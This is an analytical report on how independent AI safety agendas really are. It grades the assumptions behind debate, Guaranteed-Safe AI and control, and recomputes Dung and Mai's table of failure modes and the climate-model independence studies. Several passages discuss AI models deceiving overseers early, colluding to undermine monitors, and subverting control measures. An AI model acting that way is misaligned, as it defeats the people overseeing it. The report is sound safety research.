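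Researchers also still differ in how abstractly they work, and the review's "general approach" field records something close to this. But one gap has narrowed since Krakovna called for more experiments on reward hacking, in which a system gets reward in unintended ways. The review now lists several such experiments.

The line between specified and learned goals has blurred because developers now write out values and rules in ordinary language and then train models to follow them. Guaranteed-Safe AI, which relies on formal specifications, is still clearly at the specified end. For Krakovna, modularity concerned the design of the AI itself. The main difference now is between changing the model, as in character training, and surrounding it with classifiers and monitors that should prevent harm even if the model is unsafe.

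None of the four axes covers how hard an AI will work against its overseers, which is the subject of the review's target case. A table made today should also cover this.

Krakovna considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped cover the space of reasonable assumptions, and valued MIRI's controversial work partly because no other group shared its combination of assumptions. The requirement that assumptions be reasonable matters because an agenda that needs a very improbable one adds little to P_any, however unusual the agenda is.

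An agenda's position on an axis also doesn't show what would happen if its assumption were wrong. High-Actuation Spaces is at the low-similarity end, but its method should work on any substrate, including the current one. If future systems resembled today's, it would lose most of its advantage but could still succeed. Techniques that steer a model's internals would no longer have a way to succeed if the substrate changed.

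### Testing whether an assumption is essential

A simple test is to suppose the assumption is false and ask whether the agenda could still succeed. The assumption is essential if the agenda could not succeed, helpful if success would be harder, and unnecessary if nothing would change. Helpful assumptions are worth recording separately from essential ones because a shared assumption puts a ceiling on P_any only when it is essential.

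Before applying the test, the analyst has to define success for the agenda and decide how much the agenda can change and still count as the same one. Without a limit on change, almost no assumption would be essential, because researchers can always switch to another idea when one fails.

**Debate.** Debate assumes that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. If this is false, the debater with the false answer wins at least as often, the verdict carries no useful information about the truth, and training rewards skilful deception. Debaters may still expose failures that don't occur in normal use, and people can confirm some of those directly by running the model again. That would be useful as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), but debate can't supervise systems more capable than the judge unless the assumption holds.

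**Guaranteed-Safe AI.** This agenda would have an AI produce outputs, such as computer code, with a quantitative guarantee that they comply with a formal specification and a model of the world. Arb Research notes that it does not require a solution to eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but does not say), but does require one to the problem of ontology (roughly, how to match the concepts in a formal model to the things people care about). The test gives the same result. A checker can compare the output with the specification even if nobody can extract the model's hidden knowledge, but if nobody can match the concepts, an action can be harmful despite a valid proof. Without a solution to ontology, the agenda could not provide a guarantee for general-purpose AI, but a narrower version would survive because some requirements concern only the software, for example that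 a sorting program returns a sorted list.

**Control.** Researchers in this agenda suppose that early transformative AIs are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. The supposition sets what the precautions should withstand, which makes control less dependent on good luck. If the AIs turn out to be aligned, the work still gets done, though under stricter precautions than necessary. Control does depend on its monitors being effective against the AIs they watch. If they aren't, people could inspect every output themselves, but they would get little useful work done.

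| Assumption | Debate | Guaranteed-Safe AI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims are easier to argue for than false ones | Essential | Not needed | Not needed |
| Formal concepts can be matched to what people care about | Not needed | Essential | Not needed |
| People can read a model's hidden knowledge | Helpful | Not needed | Helpful |
| Automated checkers withstand the AIs they check | Not needed | Essential | Essential |
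| Early transformative AIs are misaligned | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The grades are this report's judgements, and someone who works on these agendas might change a few of them. Under the table's current grades, Guaranteed-Safe AI and control share an essential assumption, and debate shares none with either.

This depends on the wording of the fourth row. Debate doesn't need that assumption because its judge is a person. If the row said that whoever or whatever checks the AI must withstand it, all three agendas would share the assumption. Splitting one assumption into several hides what the agendas have in common, much as splitting one agenda into several inflates the count. But the broader wording is too broad, because it combines gullible people and faulty software, which are different weaknesses and are also separate in the review's list of problems. A good row states a claim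 that a single discovery could refute for every agenda that needs it.

### A first number from the problem tags

Filling in such a table for 57 agendas would take a long time, so it is tempting to use data that already exist. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) has the number of agendas that address each of 13 problems, which come from a 2023 list by the researcher known as davidad:

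| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| AIs with different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources | 8 |
| A contained AI might escape | 8 |
| An AI pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction | 6 |
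| Actions to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| Humans may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| Preventing one may require plans too complex to understand | 0 |

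The inverse Simpson index is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each problem's share of the tags. There are 128 tags, and the squares of the 13 counts add up to 2,470, so the index is 128² / 2,470, or about 6.6. This means the tags are as concentrated as if they were spread equally over six or seven problems. The three most common problems account for 79 of the 128 tags, or 62%.

The tags record which problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded, not whether it will succeed or what its success depends on. The index would still be 6.6 if every agenda in the review depended on the same false assumption, so it doesn't measure how many independent approaches AI safety has.

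Individual agendas also show that shared tags don't reliably indicate shared assumptions. Reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, has exactly the same two tags as asymptotic guarantees, which tries to prove that a safety process would work given enough resources. If it turned out that nobody can decompose large models into understandable parts, that would badly damage reverse engineering but leave the proofs in asymptotic guarantees intact. Activation engineering and causal abstractions have no tag in common, although both need researchers to find human concepts in the internal activity of neural networks.

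The index is a rough measure even of attention. It weights every tag equally, so the learning-theoretic agenda, with three tags and an estimated staff of three, counts for more than the safeguards agenda, with two tags and over a hundred staff. It also leaves out some of the largest efforts in the field, because fifteen agendas have no tags. These include control and all six iterative-alignment entries, which together have an estimated staff of more than 500.

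Splitting an entry can also raise or lower this index. If the editors split debate into five entries with the same tags, the index falls from 6.6 to 6.4, because debate's two problems are already common. If they split Scientist AI, the index rises to 6.9, because two of its three problems are less common.

### Errors in the source data

The theory-of-change texts look like a better source of assumptions than the tags, but some are not specific to one agenda. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's page on steering, *Inference-time* (2025), has the same theory of change, word for word, as its page *Inoculation prompting* (2025). The text lists about ten assumptions, including that models do not develop hidden goals of their own and that alignment is a superficial feature of a model. It appears once in the full review, as the general theory of change for iterative alignment, and the individual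 pages inherited it.

The techniques are quite different. Steering alters a model's internal representations or its word probabilities while it runs, without changing its weights. Inoculation prompting means asking a model to misbehave mildly during training, so that it does not learn from small misdeeds to behave badly in general. The two may well share some assumptions, since the editors had reasons for grouping them, but their identical text is not evidence that they share all of them. Activation engineering also steers a model's outputs by altering its internal activity, but it is in another section with a different theory of change. A program that compared the texts would classify steering as identical to inoculation prompting and different from activation engineering, even though steering is much closer to activation engineering as a method.

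An inherited paragraph can have a large effect on an estimate. Suppose an analyst gives all 74 agendas equal weight and uses Leinster and Cobbold's similarity formula, with a similarity of 1 between the six iterative-alignment entries and 0 between all other pairs. The effective number of agendas is then 74² / (68 + 6²) = 5,476/104, or about 53, which is 21 fewer than the number listed.

The review has also contained plain mistakes. One entry covers work by the company AE Studio on neglected approaches to alignment. A reader who identified the work as their own reported that all three paper titles in the entry were invented, although the links led to real papers, and that the one critique listed did not exist. The reader suspected that a language model had made them up and nobody had caught it. Arb Research has since corrected the entry, and both the review and Shallow Review of Technical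 AI Safety's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* now have the real titles and omit the invented critique. At least one other error remains in the review, which credits a paper on inoculation prompting to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry and to Said Boulite and colleagues in another.

Mistaken tags change the tag counts, unlike mistakes in titles and authors. In the comments on *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024* (2024), the previous edition, a reader asked the editors to remove an agenda's tag for the problem of bargaining with a superintelligence, and to change the agenda's target case from worst to pessimistic. Only three agendas have that tag in the 2025 edition, so removing it from one would reduce its count by a third. Anyone who builds a table of assumptions from the review should ask the researchers behind each agenda to check its column and, specifically, to say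 what would make them give up the agenda.

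## Estimating dependence from shared failure modes

Techniques that fail under the same conditions are dependent, so a table of the conditions under which each technique would fail gives some evidence about how many separate chances of success they provide. Dung and Mai made such a table for seven techniques, in a study released as a preprint in October 2025 and published in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. As far as they know, nobody had looked at the question in any detail before.

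### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai wanted typical examples of four influential families of techniques. RLHF and RLAIF train models using feedback. Debate, weak-to-strong generalization and iterated amplification are forms of scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Representation engineering represents methods that work on a model's internals, and Scientist AI represents safety by design.

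They also distinguish specific failure modes from general ones. A specific failure mode affects a narrow family of similar techniques. Debate, for instance, fails if people are no easier to persuade of truths than of falsehoods. A general failure mode can affect techniques that have little in common technically, which makes it a bigger threat to defence in depth. Dung and Mai kept to seven general ones, which they took from their own critical reading of the techniques and from the literature:

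- Unpaid safety tax. Making a system safe costs money or performance, and developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost. A rule to build only AI of the 2010 standard would prevent catastrophe, but many developers would ignore it.
- Capability gains. AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Early deception. Early in their development, models acquire a strong tendency to pretend to share human goals.
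- Collusion. AI systems cooperate to undermine a technique that uses some of them to monitor or train others.
- Emergent misalignment. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many unrelated areas.
- Hard evaluation. Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Dangerous generalization. A model behaves well in alignment training and dangerously in new situations.

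In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable to the condition, and "?" means Dung and Mai found the case unclear or mixed.

| Technique | Unpaid safety tax | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
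| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Each entry rests on a short argument, and four of the arguments are especially open to dispute.

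For debate and early deception, Dung and Mai enter "no" because formal results show that honest strategies can win debates, so a successful debate would expose a deceptive model. Those results depend on idealized assumptions. Dung and Mai also leave open whether a small amount of debate training would stop deception from emerging early.

The original emergent misalignment experiments mostly used OpenAI's models, and the public does not know whether OpenAI trained them with AI feedback (RLAIF). Dung and Mai enter "yes" for emergent misalignment under RLAIF because it gives a model much the same feedback as RLHF and uses the same kind of algorithm to train the model on it. This is plausible, but it means the RLAIF and RLHF rows look alike partly because Dung and Mai assumed they would.

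The argument that capability gains would not make representation engineering fail is that the technique finds the circuits that drive a behaviour, and so should work on a system of any capability. This assumes that researchers could still find those circuits in a far more capable system. Elsewhere in the study, Dung and Mai mention that the technique might fail if important behaviours have no stable internal representation.

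**Scientist AI and early deception.** A system must have goals before it can deceive anyone to further them, and Scientist AI is supposed to have none. But Dung and Mai also think goal-directed behaviour may emerge almost inevitably in sufficiently capable systems, which would make such deception possible again.

All 49 entries are the theoretical judgements of two authors. They call the analysis a "highly exploratory and uncertain" proof of concept and expect experiments to revise it.

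### Groups and recommendations

Dung and Mai sort the techniques into three groups by the size of the safety tax. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have a low tax and share almost all their failure modes, because all three build on the standard sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have a high tax and mostly avoid those failure modes. Debate and representation engineering have a moderate tax and complement each other, since of the two, only representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception and only debate is vulnerable to collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation.

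Their recommendations follow from this grouping. They find Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising, but doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will pay for them. Publicly funded projects may be better placed to do so. They prefer Scientist AI because it needs no human annotation and has no obvious ceiling on performance. They also want political action to influence the pace of AI development and make developers more willing to accept a safety tax.

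They recommend that the large AI companies, which already have the infrastructure, research how to fit debate into standard training, with representation engineering as an additional layer if debate helps. They also call for more work on how models generalize from alignment training, since six of the seven techniques are vulnerable to dangerous generalization. They think researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the other techniques.

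### Counting by overlap

There is more than one way to calculate an effective number from the table. The calculations in the rest of this section are this report's own.

One way is to measure how similar two techniques are by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of failure modes they share divided by the number that affect at least one of them. If "?" counts as no failure, RLHF and debate are each vulnerable to five conditions. They share four, and six affect at least one of them, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67. The overlaps for all the pairs are:

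| | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.17 |
| RLAIF | | 1 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Weak-to-strong | | | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Debate | | | | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Representation engineering | | | | | 0 | 0.33 |
| Scientist AI | | | | | | 0.50 |

These 21 overlaps add up to 7.69. With all seven techniques weighted equally, Leinster and Cobbold's similarity formula gives 7² / (7 + 2 × 7.69) = 49/22.4, so they count as about 2.2 techniques. If "?" counts as failure, the overlaps add up to 8.46 and the result is 49/23.9, or about 2.05.

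Together, RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization count as 9 / (3 + 2 × (0.83 + 0.83 + 1)), or 1.08, independent approaches. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes all current techniques for managing AI risk as flawed, but states that layering them can offer much stronger protection. If Dung and Mai are right, layering these three will not do so, because they add up to hardly more than one layer. However, the update also covers safeguards that are not in Dung and Mai's table, such as monitoring after deployment.

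### Counting by joint failure

Overlap compares only two techniques at a time, but someone funding alternatives needs to know how likely all seven are to fail together. The table also helps estimate this, because it shows which combinations of conditions would make all seven fail.

If "?" counts as no failure, no single condition defeats all seven techniques. Scientist AI fails only if the safety tax goes unpaid, and an unpaid tax defeats only one other technique, iterated amplification. Dangerous generalization defeats the remaining five, so these two conditions together defeat all seven. Four sets of three conditions also defeat every technique, and in each set all three conditions are necessary. Each set consists of an unpaid safety tax, early deception and one of capability gains, collusion, emergent misalignment or hard evaluation.

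If "?" counts as failure, four pairs of failure modes would each cause every approach to fail: dangerous generalization with an unpaid safety tax, dangerous generalization with capability gains, dangerous generalization with collusion, and an unpaid safety tax with early deception.

Probabilities require a model, and the simplest is crude. Suppose that each condition holds with probability q, independently of the others, and that it defeats every technique vulnerable to it. "?" again counts as no failure. All seven techniques then fail if the safety tax goes unpaid and either of two things happens:

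- generalization is dangerous, with probability q, or
- generalization is safe, but early deception defeats representation engineering and at least one of the other four conditions defeats debate, with probability (1 − q) × q × (1 − (1 − q)^4).

The probability that all seven fail is therefore q × [q + (1 − q) × q × (1 − (1 − q)^4)]. At q = 0.3, this is 0.3 × [0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.76], or about 0.138.

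A technique with m failure modes fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. At q = 0.3, this probability is 0.83 each for RLHF and debate, 0.88 each for RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization, 0.51 each for representation engineering and iterated amplification, and 0.30 for Scientist AI. If the techniques failed independently, the probability that all seven fail would be the product of these probabilities, 0.042. The any-success equivalent is 7 × ln(0.138) / ln(0.042), or about 4.4.

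At q = 0.1, all seven fail with probability 0.013, compared with 0.00013 if they were independent, so they are equivalent to about 3.4 independent techniques. The rarer conditions make the techniques much safer, but dependence now multiplies the chance of joint failure by about a hundred instead of about three. As q approaches zero, the equivalent number slowly approaches 2, the size of the smallest set of conditions that defeats all seven. It is still 2.7 at q = 0.01.

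### Why the two counts disagree

The overlap formula gives a count of 2.2, while the joint-failure calculation gives 3.4 or 4.4 from the same table. The overlap formula averages similarity over all pairs of techniques. Four of the seven techniques (RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and debate) have nearly the same failure modes, which raises the average and lowers the count.

Joint failure depends instead on the techniques that are hardest to defeat. Representation engineering is vulnerable to only two conditions. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are also vulnerable to both, so they fail whenever representation engineering does. Likewise, iterated amplification fails whenever Scientist AI does. A funder could therefore drop these four techniques and keep only debate, representation engineering and Scientist AI without changing the probability of joint failure.

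The set counts as 4.4 techniques even though only three of them matter, because the unit is a technique of average strength among the seven. At q = 0.3, such a technique fails with probability 0.042^(1/7), or 0.64, and the three that matter are mostly stronger than this. Measured against their own failure probabilities, the three count as 2.9 techniques at q = 0.3 and 2.7 at q = 0.1, so they are close to independent of one another.

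Adding the techniques one group at a time shows how much each contributes. At q = 0.3, the probability that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization all fail is 0.83, the same as for RLHF alone. Adding representation engineering lowers this to 0.51, then debate lowers it to 0.46 and Scientist AI to 0.138. Adding iterated amplification doesn't change it.

Dung and Mai advise combining debate with representation engineering, although debate contributes little in this model. The two complement each other, as the study says, since they share only one failure mode. But debate is vulnerable to five conditions, so in this model it often fails when representation engineering does. Representation engineering and Scientist AI make a better pair. They share no failure modes, and the probability that both fail is 0.51 × 0.30 = 0.153, nearly as low as the probability that all seven techniques fail.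 However, Scientist AI is one of the two techniques that Dung and Mai doubt private companies will pay for.

### Where the text and the table differ

Dung and Mai's text does not always match their table, and the preprint and the published version have the same discrepancies.

For iterated amplification, the table has "no" under early deception and collusion, but according to the text, the AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The study's closing discussion also lists debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception might not threaten, so the "no" under early deception is probably a mistake.

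The table has "?" for Scientist AI under capability gains, but the conclusion in the text is that they are a failure mode. Even without goals of its own, a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools, or people could misuse it.

The table has "yes" for representation engineering under dangerous generalization, and the main text calls this a key failure mode. A sentence in the discussion, however, treats the technique as vulnerable to early deception but not to dangerous generalization. That sentence is probably a mistake, because a few paragraphs later the discussion counts six of the seven techniques as vulnerable to dangerous generalization, which is possible only if representation engineering is one of them.

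The next table repeats the calculations for each version. Both versions of the text count the remaining question marks as no failure.

| Version | Count by overlap | Pairs of conditions that defeat all seven | All fail, q = 0.3 | Any-success equivalent | All fail, q = 0.1 | Any-success equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, "?" as no failure | 2.2 | Unpaid tax and generalization | 0.138 | 4.4 | 0.013 | 3.4 |
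| Table, "?" as failure | 2.05 | Generalization with unpaid tax, capability gains or collusion; unpaid tax and deception | 0.260 | 4.1 | 0.036 | 3.0 |
| Text, representation engineering vulnerable to generalization | 2.0 | Generalization with unpaid tax or capability gains; capability gains and deception | 0.245 | 4.4 | 0.030 | 3.2 |
| Text, representation engineering not vulnerable to generalization | 2.1 | Capability gains and deception | 0.138 | 5.0 | 0.013 | 3.6 |

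The effective numbers barely change, but correcting two rows to match the main text raises the chance of joint failure from 0.138 to 0.245 at q = 0.3. If the discussion is right about representation engineering, the chance returns to 0.138, but the pair of conditions to worry about is entirely different. A funder who relied on the first row would fund work on lowering the safety tax and on generalization, while one who relied on the last row would fund work on deception and on techniques that survive sudden jumps in capability.

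The corrections also undermine one of the study's conclusions. Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification as the techniques with the fewest failure modes. But representation engineering already ties with iterated amplification in the table, with two failure modes each, and iterated amplification has four in the text.

Reversing the four disputable entries one at a time has a smaller effect. With "?" counted as no failure and q = 0.3, the chance of joint failure is 0.138. It rises to 0.153 if early deception can defeat debate, to 0.182 if capability gains can defeat representation engineering, and to 0.201 if early deception can defeat Scientist AI. It doesn't change if RLAIF resists emergent misalignment. An analyst with limited time should therefore check the rows for representation engineering and Scientist AI most carefully.

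### Conditions missing from the table

The choice of columns matters at least as much as the entries. Without the column for the safety tax, Scientist AI would have no definite failure mode, and the model would give a zero probability of joint failure, which is not credible. Scientist AI looks safe partly because Dung and Mai left out specific failure modes, such as researchers being unable to train the kind of system it proposes.

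Leaving out failure modes that affect only one technique makes the techniques look both safer and more alike than they are. If each technique has one such failure mode, also with probability 0.3, the count by overlap rises from 2.2 to 2.7 and the any-success equivalent rises from 4.4 to 5.0. But the chance that all seven fail also rises, from 0.138 to 0.25.

The seven also leave out some general failure modes, such as reward hacking. The training method MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) points out that MONA's guarantees depend on the quality of an overseer's approval of each action. MONA thus removes one failure mode but adds a dependence on good oversight, which RLHF and debate also need. Dung and Mai's table would show only the dependence, because it has no column for reward hacking.

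*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives an example that fits none of the seven columns. A user asks a model to build a secure chat application and forbids it to attack software. The model finds a vulnerability and never exploits it, but its workaround may reveal where the vulnerability is. The model has followed its instructions, so a technique that only made it more obedient wouldn't help. The paper also argues that verification, guardrails and alignment during training each leave important failure modes unaddressed. This suggests that including the safeguards Dung and Mai set aside would add columns as well as rows.

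Omitting a condition distorts the estimate most if that condition defeats every technique. Dung and Mai mention one candidate, which is that every technique relies on fallible people to write the code and on hardware that can break. If such a condition has a 0.01 chance of defeating all seven techniques, the probability of joint failure at q = 0.1 rises from 0.013 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.013, or 0.023.

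*SAGE* (2026), a proposal for guardrails on generative AI, gives a general result about such conditions. The result assumes that a shared cause degrades all the layers of protection with probability at most γ, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. As the layers improve, the upper bound on the chance that they all fail falls towards γ, but not below it. If γ exceeds the risk a developer can accept, better layers cannot make the system certifiably safe, and the developer has to reduce γ itself. *SAGE* recommends layers from different vendors, with different training data and policies. In Dung and Mai's table, the corresponding floor at q = 0.3 is 0.09, the chance that both the safety tax goes unpaid and generalization is dangerous. New techniques cannot bring the risk below that if each is vulnerable to one of those two conditions.

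### Equal weights and independent conditions

The overlap formula gives every technique the same weight, although RLHF is in routine use and iterated amplification isn't. It also gives every condition the same weight, however likely it is. With equal weights, the result also depends on which techniques are listed. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, so removing one of them leaves the chance of joint failure at 0.138, but the count by overlap rises from 2.2 to 2.4 and the any-success equivalent at q = 0.3 falls from 4.4 to 3.9. The chance of joint failure is therefore the safer number to compare between lists.

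Using the same q for all seven conditions is also unrealistic. Dung and Mai expect that private companies won't be willing to pay for the expensive techniques. If companies are certain not to pay the safety tax, and each of the other six conditions still has a probability of 0.3, then Scientist AI and iterated amplification fail, and the chance of joint failure rises from 0.138 to 0.46.

The conditions are also unlikely to be independent. Dung and Mai's example of dangerous generalization is a model that behaves well in training and changes abruptly elsewhere, which is very close to early deception. If the two were really one condition, the chance of joint failure would fall to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, because representation engineering could fail in only one way instead of two. But if an unpaid safety tax and dangerous generalization always occurred together, perhaps because developers in a race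 neglect both costly methods and careful testing, the chance that all seven techniques fail would rise to 0.3.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest Bayesian belief networks, which could handle such links. Some developers of safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) use these networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Each uncertain claim has a node and a table of how probable it is given the claims it depends on. For Dung and Mai's conditions, an analyst could, for example, add a node for competition between developers and link it to the safety tax and to capability gains. The analyst would still need a source for the probabilities, but the network would make the assumptions about dependence explicit.

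### Vulnerable techniques may still work

The model's harshest assumption is that a condition always defeats the techniques vulnerable to it. Dung and Mai's definition only requires a failure mode to create a non-negligible chance of failure, and their table doesn't show whether that chance is 5% or 95%.

Suppose instead that each condition that holds has an independent 50% chance of defeating each vulnerable technique. At q = 0.3, the chance that all seven fail drops from 0.138 to about 0.010, compared with 0.0014 if the techniques were independent. The equivalent number of independent techniques rises only from 4.4 to 4.9. Because the absolute risk changes by a factor of fourteen, the table is a poor guide to it, but a better guide to how much of the benefit of seven techniques is lost to dependence. The near-duplicates also become useful, because RLAIF might survive a condition that defeats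 RLHF.

This is least reassuring when the threat is a capable AI that tries to make the techniques fail. In *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), Millidge worried that such an AI could break every defence at once, and the table gives some idea of which ones it could break. It could cause both early deception and collusion, since AI systems would do these themselves. Together, these can defeat RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization, debate and representation engineering. In the text's version they can also defeat iterated amplification, which leaves only Scientist AI.

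Dung and Mai give even Scientist AI a question mark for collusion. They think it might collude if developers used it to control another AI that pursues goals, though they also think a system without goals would plausibly have no reason to. If they are wrong about that, a deceptive and colluding AI could defeat all seven techniques. Treating early deception and collusion as independent events, each with a small probability, would then badly understate the risk, because the same AI would cause both.

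## Tracing common origins and interpreting agreement

A table of failure modes relies on judgements about failures that mostly haven't happened yet. A technique's origins are often easier to establish because they are facts about the past. Two techniques that come from the same code, teachers or data may have inherited the same mistake. Climate scientists have studied this kind of dependence closely. Dozens of groups run climate models, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) often averages their results, although the groups have long borrowed from one another.

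### Counting 24 climate models

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models 24 models from the collection behind the IPCC's 2007 assessment amounted to. For 35 quantities, such as rainfall and air temperature, they mapped how each model's average climate for 1979–1999 differed from observations. The error maps looked alike. For winter rainfall, each model's errors had a correlation of between 0.52 and 0.81 with the average error of all the models. Pennell and Reichler subtracted this common error from each map, in proportion to how strongly the model shared it, and applied two estimation methods to the remaining errors.

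One method, the eigenvalue count, was applied to the correlations between the models' error maps and gave an estimate of 7.5 independent models. The other, the Z-method, calculates the correlation, across the 24 models, between the errors at two distant places. Over many pairs of places, these correlations vary by chance, and they vary more when there are fewer independent models. After a standard transformation, their variance for k independent models is about 1/(k − 3), so k can be calculated from the observed variance. This gave 9. Both figures are averages over quantities, and the estimates for single quantities ranged from about 3 to 15.

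Nine pairs of models were especially similar, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. But when Pennell and Reichler removed six of these models, the effective number rose by less than 10%. Most of the dependence was spread across the whole collection, so an analyst who looked only for models with an obvious common origin would have missed it.

The treatment of the common error matters more than the choice of method. When Pennell and Reichler left it in, the eigenvalue count fell to between three and four. The Z-method result hardly changed, because calculating its correlations removes the average error. With the common error included, the typical correlation between two models was about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity. By this report's own arithmetic, at a correlation of 0.4 the averaging formula gives 24 / (1 + 23 × 0.4), so the 24 models are equivalent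 to about 2.4 independent ones.

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, argued that counting about eight independent climate models implies unrealistic confidence for models with so many limitations in common. If eight independent models were each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance of all eight missing on the same side would be 2 × 0.5^8, or 1 in 128. The models' estimates of the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ran from 2.1 to 4.4 °C, so scientists could then be 99% sure that the true value lay in that range.

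One problem is that the figure of eight describes the variety left after subtracting the common error, which is what would make every model err in the same direction. With three or four effective models, the same reasoning gives a 1 in 4 or 1 in 8 chance that they all err in the same direction (again this report's arithmetic). In AI safety, the worry is that everything fails together, so an analyst should leave the common error in.

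### A family tree of code

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models using papers, model documentation and the websites of research centres. They grouped models with the same oldest ancestor into 14 families, or 12 main ones in the 2023 version. They made one exception, which they acknowledged was subjective, by splitting a very large family whose two branches had separated in the 1980s.

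In the latest collection of climate models, the three largest families supplied 32, 27 and 12 model runs, about 70% of the total. They had supplied 52% of the previous collection and 50% of the one that Pennell and Reichler studied. The latest collection therefore had about 101 runs, and the squared shares of the three families add up to 0.185. The smaller families add between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on how the remaining runs are divided among them. By the inverse Simpson index, the runs are equivalent to about five families of equal size (this report's calculation).

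Access to code largely explains which climate model families grew. The largest family has publicly available code, and the second largest has a licence that is widely used in Europe. Models with private code have few descendants outside their own centres. A family's size therefore isn't necessarily evidence that its design is the best. Most models in the previous collection were also strongly tied to their predecessors, according to *Climate model genealogy*, so agreement between an old and a new generation is weaker evidence than it looks.

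Kuma and colleagues then tested whether ancestry predicts results. All six models in the British HadAM family were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than average, and all five in the UCLA family were less sensitive. But models in the two largest families were spread widely around the average. In a 2024 summary of the work, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium suggests this is because each group tunes the shared components to fit its own model. Common ancestry is thus a reason to suspect dependence, but an analyst still has to check how much dependence remains.

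They also compared several ways of weighting the climate models. The two latest collections differ in their average climate feedbacks, the processes that amplify or dampen warming. When every run had equal weight, the typical difference was 67 milliwatts per square metre per degree. Giving equal weight to each family reduced it to 37, whereas giving equal weight to each institute increased it to 92. A smaller difference doesn't prove that a weighting is right, but the result suggests that knowing a research group's employer is a poor substitute for knowing what earlier work the group built on.

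### Similar output and similar construction

Two models can produce similar output because one was copied from the other or because both are accurate. Annan and Hargreaves found unusually similar temperature maps in a French and an American model with no obvious connection, and thought it would be wrong to penalise the models for this. Related models can also produce dissimilar output, as the two large families show. Kuma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers generated a set of hydrological models with known ancestry and could not fully reconstruct that ancestry from the models' output.

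*Model Independence Day* (Gavin, 2018), a post on the climate-science blog RealClimate, distinguishes models that are really the same from models with separate histories that happen to share a false assumption. A family tree reveals only the first kind. Finding the second requires a table of assumptions, so an analyst of AI safety needs both the tree and the table.

Annan and Hargreaves wanted a definition of independence that did not depend on choosing a threshold for similarity, so they used the ordinary statistical one. A and B are independent given S if someone who already knows S would not change their prediction of A after learning B. They treat probabilities as a researcher's own beliefs, so researchers can disagree about whether A and B are independent.

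Annan and Hargreaves give the example of a researcher who sees the unlabelled output of 24 models and has to say which came from CSIRO3.0, an Australian model. With no other information, the researcher gives each output a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. The researcher then sees the labelled output of a later version, CSIRO3.5, and, knowing that the two models are related, favours the outputs that most resemble it. Annan and Hargreaves tested this on nine pairs of models, each pair from the same centre, using probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, from the most similar output to the least. The right answer received a typical probability of 0.09, more than double the blind guess, so the paired models were not independent.

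They also found that the best prediction of a model from a known relative was a weighted average, with about 60% of the weight on the average of all the models and 40% on the relative. To keep a related pair from skewing the average, they would give each member a weight of 1/1.4, or about 0.7. The pair then counts as about 1.4 models, as in the averaging formula for two models with a correlation of 0.4.

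This game would also work for AI safety techniques. A researcher could try to pick out one technique's record of failures from an unlabelled set, before and after seeing the record of a technique with the same origins. But two models are independent to a person who doesn't know they are related, or in Annan and Hargreaves's words, "ignorance implies independence." A funder who knows little about a list of agendas would therefore overestimate how many independent chances of success it contains. The game also can't detect an error that all the models share, because it compares them only with each other, not with the real climate.

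### Inheritances to record for AI safety

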